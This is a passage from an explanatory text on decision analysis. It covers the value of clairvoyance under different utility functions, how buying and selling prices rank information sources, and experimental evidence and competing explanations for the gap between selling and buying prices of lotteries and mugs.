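The left-hand side describes Paulina if she buys the information. Half the time D is $375 and she gambles, and the other half she takes the $250. The right-hand side describes her without the information, when she prefers the gamble to the $250. The solution is $44.66. Subtracting certain equivalents would give $44.62. Her PISP, the least she would accept to give up free clairvoyance, is $44.80.

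The value of several pieces of information together is not always the sum of their separate values, even with the delta property. Kay, who has exponential utility, can invest in a venture whose payoffs, shown in the table, depend on two stocks.

| | Stock B up | Stock B down |
|---|---|---|
| Stock A up (probability 0.4) | $600 | −$300 |
| Stock A down (probability 0.6) | $500 | −$400 |

Stock B goes up with probability 0.9 if stock A goes up and 0.1 if A goes down. Without information, Kay would not invest. Clairvoyance about A is worth $116.80 to her, and clairvoyance about B is worth $164.71, the same as clairvoyance about both. Once she knows about B, learning about A cannot change her decision, because she makes money if B goes up and loses money if it goes down. If she already knew about A, she would pay a further $47.91 to learn about B.

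Whether people who are more averse to risk should pay more for information depends on what they would do without it. The next table shows the value of clairvoyance for someone with exponential utility who can accept or decline an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50.

| Risk tolerance | Choice without information | Value without information | Value with free clairvoyance | Value of clairvoyance |
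|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Decline | $0 | $28.31 | $28.31 |
| $100 | Decline | $0 | $37.99 | $37.99 |
| $250 | Accept | $13.91 | $45.03 | $31.12 |
| Infinite | Accept | $25.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 |

Clairvoyance gives someone who would otherwise decline the deal a chance of winning $100, which is worth more to a less risk-averse person. If they would otherwise accept, it removes the chance of losing $50, which is worth more to a more risk-averse person. *Monotonicity of the Selling Price of Information with Risk Aversion* (Bakir, 2015) proves that the selling price of information follows this pattern for many other utility functions, under conditions on how risk aversion changes with wealth. The buying price is less predictable when the person would accept the deal without information. Bakir suggests this is because a seller of information receives money and then makes a single uninformed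 decision, whereas a buyer is poorer in every decision they might make after hearing the answer.

### Ranking sources of information

Buying and selling prices can also rank information differently. Hazen and Sounderpandian (1999), in *Lottery Acquisition versus Information Acquisition*, show that a consistent person can prefer source A to source B when both are free but be willing to pay more for B. They also show that for any collection of deals, there is a decision problem with information sources that have the same buying and selling prices as those deals.

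We can turn the toss and the sure $40 into such a problem. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100 can make one of two bets, or neither. The first wins $100 if a hidden coin shows heads. The second wins $40 if they correctly name the colour of a hidden card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Either bet loses $90 if lost, so without information they would decline both. Seeing the coin gives them an even chance of $100 or nothing, and seeing the card gives them a sure $40. If either were free to see, they would choose the coin, but they would pay up to $40 to see the card and only up to $38.20 to see the coin.

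The selling price always ranks information sources in the order a person would prefer them if they were free, but the buying price may not. Bakır and Klutke (2011) explain in *Information and preference reversals in lotteries* that paying for information lowers the buyer's wealth, which can change their attitude to risk.

These reversals may usually be small. In one of Bakır and Klutke's examples, someone with $130 prefers one source when both are free but would pay $2.95 for it and $2.98 for the other. Many of their other counterexamples have similarly close values. The $1.80 gap between the coin and the card is larger because the possible win is as large as the person's wealth. Bakır and Klutke also prove that a risk-averse person with decreasing absolute risk aversion will not reverse their ranking at a given wealth if they rank the free sources the same way at every lower wealth down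 to zero.

An organisation may need to compare information from different departments. Abbas and Hazen consider three measures: the buying price, the increase in certain equivalent and the increase in expected utility. Within one decision problem, the last two always rank sources in the same order. Across all decision problems with the same utility function, their theorems give stricter conditions:

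- The buying price and the certain-equivalent increase give the same ranking only if utility is linear or exponential, in which case they are equal.
- The expected-utility increase gives the same ranking as either of the others only if utility is linear.

In one example, one department can decline or accept an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. Another can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble that wins $2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 otherwise. With exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $3,000, clairvoyance on the gamble raises expected utility by 0.142 in the first department and 0.123 in the second. Yet clairvoyance is worth about $459 in the first and $623 in the second, because the second department expects to make more money even without information, and each extra dollar adds less utility at that level.

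Abbas and Hazen therefore advise against comparing departments by their increases in expected utility when the organisation is not risk-neutral. With linear or exponential utility, a department whose payoffs are independent of the rest of the organisation can calculate a buying price by itself and get the same figure that headquarters would get by analysing the whole organisation.

Within a single decision problem, buying and selling prices can rank information in the same order even if utility is neither linear nor exponential. The simplest counterexample in Hazen's 2025 correction uses information sources that differ only in how detailed they are. For example, learning the exact result of a die roll also reveals whether it is even. So whatever their utility function, anyone would pay at least as much to learn the exact result as to learn only whether it is even, and would want at least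 as much to give it up.

It is much more demanding to require that buying and selling prices rank information sources the same way in every problem, because any deal can be matched by an information source in some problem. If a deal's two prices differed, a source worth a sure sum between them would rank above the deal's matching source by one price and below it by the other. The rankings can therefore agree in every problem only if the two prices are equal for every deal, which implies the delta property.

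## Why people state prices further apart than the theory predicts

In experiments with money lotteries, people ask about twice as much to sell a ticket as they would pay to buy it. Expected utility theory also predicts a gap, but only of a cent or less for a small deal and an ordinary level of wealth. Researchers disagree about what causes the rest.

### How to elicit the two prices

A person has to be in the right starting position before naming a price. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,000 US adults. To get a selling price, they gave participants a ticket with a 50% chance of 10,000 points (about $10) and let them keep it or sell it. To get a buying price, they gave participants 10,000 points and let them exchange some of the points for the same ticket.

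Most people find it easier to accept or reject a particular price than to name their exact threshold, so an analyst can narrow the threshold down from above and below. An owner of the toss for $100 or nothing might sell for $70 but not for $20, then for $50 but not for $35, and so on until the answers become hard. Chapman and colleagues gave participants a list of choices between the ticket and different sums of money. A participant's price lies between the largest sum they turn down and the smallest they accept.

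People also bargain out of habit when they state prices. In a market, a seller can gain by asking for more than their true selling price, and a buyer by offering less than their true buying price. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, removes this motive. An owner states a price, and the experimenter then draws another price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the owner sells at the drawn price. Otherwise they keep the deal. The stated price affects whether the owner sells, but not the price they receive if they do.

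The person with logarithmic utility and $100 has a PISP of $41.42 for the toss. If they state $60 and the draw is $50, they keep the toss, which is worth $8.58 less to them than the $50 they could have had. If they state $30 and the draw is $35, they sell the toss for $6.42 less than it is worth to them. A draw outside the range between the stated and true prices gives the same result as stating the true price, so misstating can only hurt. The same is true for a buyer, who buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than their stated price.

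This argument assumes that people value gambles by their expected utility. The random draw makes the pricing task itself a gamble, and someone who values gambles differently may have a reason to misstate their price.

### How large the gap is

Economists call the excess of selling prices over buying prices the endowment effect. In a classic experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to 30 of 59 students (*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, 1990). Every student marked whether they would trade at each price from $0 to $9.50, and a random draw then set the price. The median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price was $2.25.

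Another of their experiments rules out wealth as the cause. It included sellers, buyers and "choosers", who had no mug and chose between a mug and cash at each price. Sellers and choosers both ended up with either the mug or the money, so the same PISP equation applies to both. Yet the sellers' median value was $7.12, while the choosers' was $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87.

The gap is also large for money lotteries. Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur (2016), in *Who's biased?*, combined 45 studies and found that selling prices were on average 2.01 times buying prices. Paying participants according to their answers made no clear difference. Someone with logarithmic utility would need a total wealth of about $16 for their selling price to be twice their buying price for the toss for $100 or nothing.

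The gap between buying and selling prices varies a lot from person to person. On average, Chapman and colleagues' participants asked 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it, but 30% of them stated a higher buying price than selling price.

The ratio also varies between gambles. In *Empirical evaluation of four models of buying and selling prices of gambles* (Birnbaum, Yeary and colleagues, 2016), 66 students priced each of 166 gambles once as a buyer and once as a seller. The selling price averaged 1.91 times the buying price. The ratio was 2.77 when the chance of the larger prize was 1%, and 1.26 when it was 99%.

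### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Stated prices can also conflict with choices. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a higher chance of winning, and the other had a larger prize. People who chose the bet with the higher chance of winning often put a higher price on the other bet.

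Expected utility rules out choosing the safer bet while setting a higher selling price on the bet with the larger prize, a pattern called preference reversal. Buying prices can conflict with choices without violating the theory, but someone whose risk aversion decreases with wealth would then put the higher buying price on the safer bet and choose the one with the larger prize.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards for everything else. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. This accounts for the reversals, but it doesn't by itself explain why sellers ask more than buyers offer for the same bet.

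### Loss aversion

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and colleagues argue that owners treat giving up a mug as a loss, whereas choosers treat getting one as a possible gain. That is consistent with their finding that sellers stated higher prices than choosers.

Loss aversion is harder to reconcile with the evidence on lotteries. Chapman and colleagues measured it separately, using gambles that could win or lose money, and found little sign that more loss-averse people had larger gaps between their buying and selling prices. Dean and Ortoleva had earlier found a positive correlation among students, and Chapman and colleagues partly reproduced it in student samples, so the link may hold in some groups. Yechiam and colleagues add that if loss aversion inflates selling prices, these should be further from expected value than buying prices. Selling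 prices were closer in 32 of 41 studies. For small deals, prices based on expected utility are very close to expected value, so mainly the low buying prices need explaining.

Birnbaum and colleagues tested third-generation prospect theory, a version of loss aversion designed for gambles. In this model, a buyer considers how much they would gain or lose after paying, and a seller compares the money received with what the gamble would have paid. If losses count twice as much as gains, a buyer would pay $33.33 for a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, because a gain of $66.67 then balances a loss of $33.33. A seller would want $66.67.

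The two prices add up to $100, and the model implies a similar result for any probability. Suppose someone would pay at most b for a chance p of $100. If they paid b, they would gain $100 − b with probability p and lose b otherwise. The opposite gamble pays $100 with probability 1 − p, and selling it for $100 − b would give them the same chances of the same gain and loss. So the buying price of one gamble and the selling price of its opposite must add up to $100, however loss-averse the person is. For all 66 students, the sum was less than $100.

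Theorists are still trying to fix the loss-aversion explanation. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) proves that a fixed degree of loss aversion cannot make the gap between selling and buying prices disappear as the size of a transaction changes, and proposes a model in which the degree of loss aversion varies with the range of outcomes.

### Weighting by viewpoint

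Birnbaum and colleagues favour the idea that buyers give more weight to a gamble's worse outcomes and sellers to its better ones. They compared two such models, RAM and TAX, with third-generation prospect theory and with a model by Duncan Luce that treats a purchase as receiving a gamble and losing money together. The table shows how well each model fitted the average prices of 63 two-outcome gambles.

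| Model | Fitted parameters | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Third-generation prospect theory | 9 | $12.67 |
| Luce's joint-receipt model | 6 | $8.37 |
| RAM (viewpoint weighting) | 6 | $2.99 |
| TAX (viewpoint weighting) | 5 | $2.89 |

In the fitted TAX model, a buyer of the coin toss for $100 or nothing moves 33.6% of the winning outcome's weight to the losing outcome, which lowers the winning weight from 0.5 to 0.332. A seller moves 16.1% of the losing outcome's weight to the winning outcome, which raises the winning weight from 0.5 to 0.5805. Multiplying each winning weight by $100 and by a common factor of 0.833 gives a buying price of about $28 and a selling price of about $48.

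TAX also predicted a mistake that the students made with other gambles. One gamble paid $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.05. Another paid $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.10. The first gamble is better because it has at least as high a chance of reaching any given sum. Yet the students' average buying prices were $35 for the first gamble and $54 for the second, and their average selling prices were $65 for the first and $71 for the second. No utility function that increases with money could produce these prices.

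This is the best-supported explanation for gambles, although the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. Participants were asked what "a cautious buyer" should pay, which encourages attention to the worse outcomes. The model also describes the weights but doesn't explain why they differ. Birnbaum and colleagues suggest that they reflect the costs of overestimating and underestimating a gamble's value, which differ for buyers and sellers.

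### Misunderstanding the procedure

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, argued that the gap comes from participants misunderstanding how to state a price. After training and paid practice, their participants showed no gap for mugs.

The practice rounds used lotteries, however, and in those the gap remained. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden pointed this out in a reassessment with the same main title. Their new data showed the same pattern, with no gap for mugs and a persistent one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that they had only meant to test the theory on mugs. They argued that the lottery prices were unreliable because many were irrational and participants had no practice before stating them.

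Even the mug result is uncertain, since Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) failed to replicate it. Kahneman and colleagues had also run markets in tokens that participants could redeem for a stated sum. Under the same rules as the mug markets, the tokens traded almost exactly as theory predicts. That suggests participants understood how to trade, but it doesn't test whether they can work out what a gamble is worth. Misunderstanding probably contributes to the gap, but nobody has shown that removing it closes the gap for lotteries.

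### Gambling wealth

Lewandowski keeps expected utility but changes what counts as wealth. If people judge gambles against a small budget set aside for gambling, a large gap between their buying and selling prices can be consistent with expected utility. With logarithmic utility, a budget of about $44 makes the selling price of the toss for $100 or nothing 30% higher than the buying price.

The proposal doesn't fit Birnbaum and colleagues' data, in which the students' ratio of selling price to buying price fell as the chance of winning rose. With logarithmic utility and a budget of $16, the ratio for a gamble that pays $100 or nothing would rise from 1.01 at a 1% chance of winning to about 6 at a 99% chance, because a buyer can never pay more than $16.

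Chapman and colleagues' survey raises another difficulty for Lewandowski's proposal. Buyers received about $10 to spend, which should have made them less averse to risk than the sellers. Someone with a gambling budget of $5 and logarithmic utility would sell the ticket for $3.66 but, with the extra $10, would pay $4.19 for it. The survey found the opposite gap, with selling prices above buying prices. Lewandowski could reply that participants kept the $10 separate from their budget, but the proposal has no rule for what the budget includes, and Lewandowski accepts that it isn't fully testable without one. The proposal also cannot explain Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals in selling prices, which are inconsistent at any wealth.

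### Whether ownership is part of the value

A large gap on a small deal doesn't refute the theory as advice. It gives the person a reason to recheck their answers.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that the gap is often a preference rather than a mistake. Someone may value a thing more because it is theirs, and an analyst should not correct that. Expected utility can include such a preference if each outcome is described in terms of ownership as well as money.

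Attachment to what one owns doesn't produce a gap by itself. If owning a mug is worth an extra $3 to whoever has it, a buyer gets the $3 too, and both prices rise. The prices differ only if the attachment depends on how the person got the mug, or if buyers fail to foresee it. Touching the object may also contribute to the gap. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd (2025), in *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?*, point out that experimenters typically hand sellers the object as well as telling them that they own it, so the effects of touch and ownership are hard to separate.

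Attachment more plausibly explains a high price for an heirloom than for a lottery ticket, whose only use is to pay out money. For lotteries, Chapman and colleagues consider caution a better explanation than loss aversion. Someone who is unsure what a ticket is worth may refuse to sell it for less than the highest plausible value or to buy it for more than the lowest. The gap between the two prices then reflects their uncertainty, and working through the utility calculation could narrow it.

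### Checking a pair of stated prices

An analyst can check a person's two prices for a deal in three steps:

1. Both prices should lie between the deal's worst and best outcomes. Anyone who would pay $110 for the toss for $100 or nothing has made a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.
2. If the person would pay to get the deal and becomes less averse to risk as they get richer, the selling price should be at least as high as the buying price.
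3. The gap should be plausible given the person's wealth.

Suppose someone with $10,000 would sell the toss for $45 and buy it for $34, prices that match the average percentages of expected value that Chapman and colleagues found. Both prices are within the range of outcomes and in the expected order, but they differ by $11, when with logarithmic utility they should differ by less than a cent. The selling price would imply a wealth of $202.50, and the buying price about $70. The analyst could ask whether the person would rather receive the toss or $45 as a gift, and then whether they would really turn down the toss at $35.
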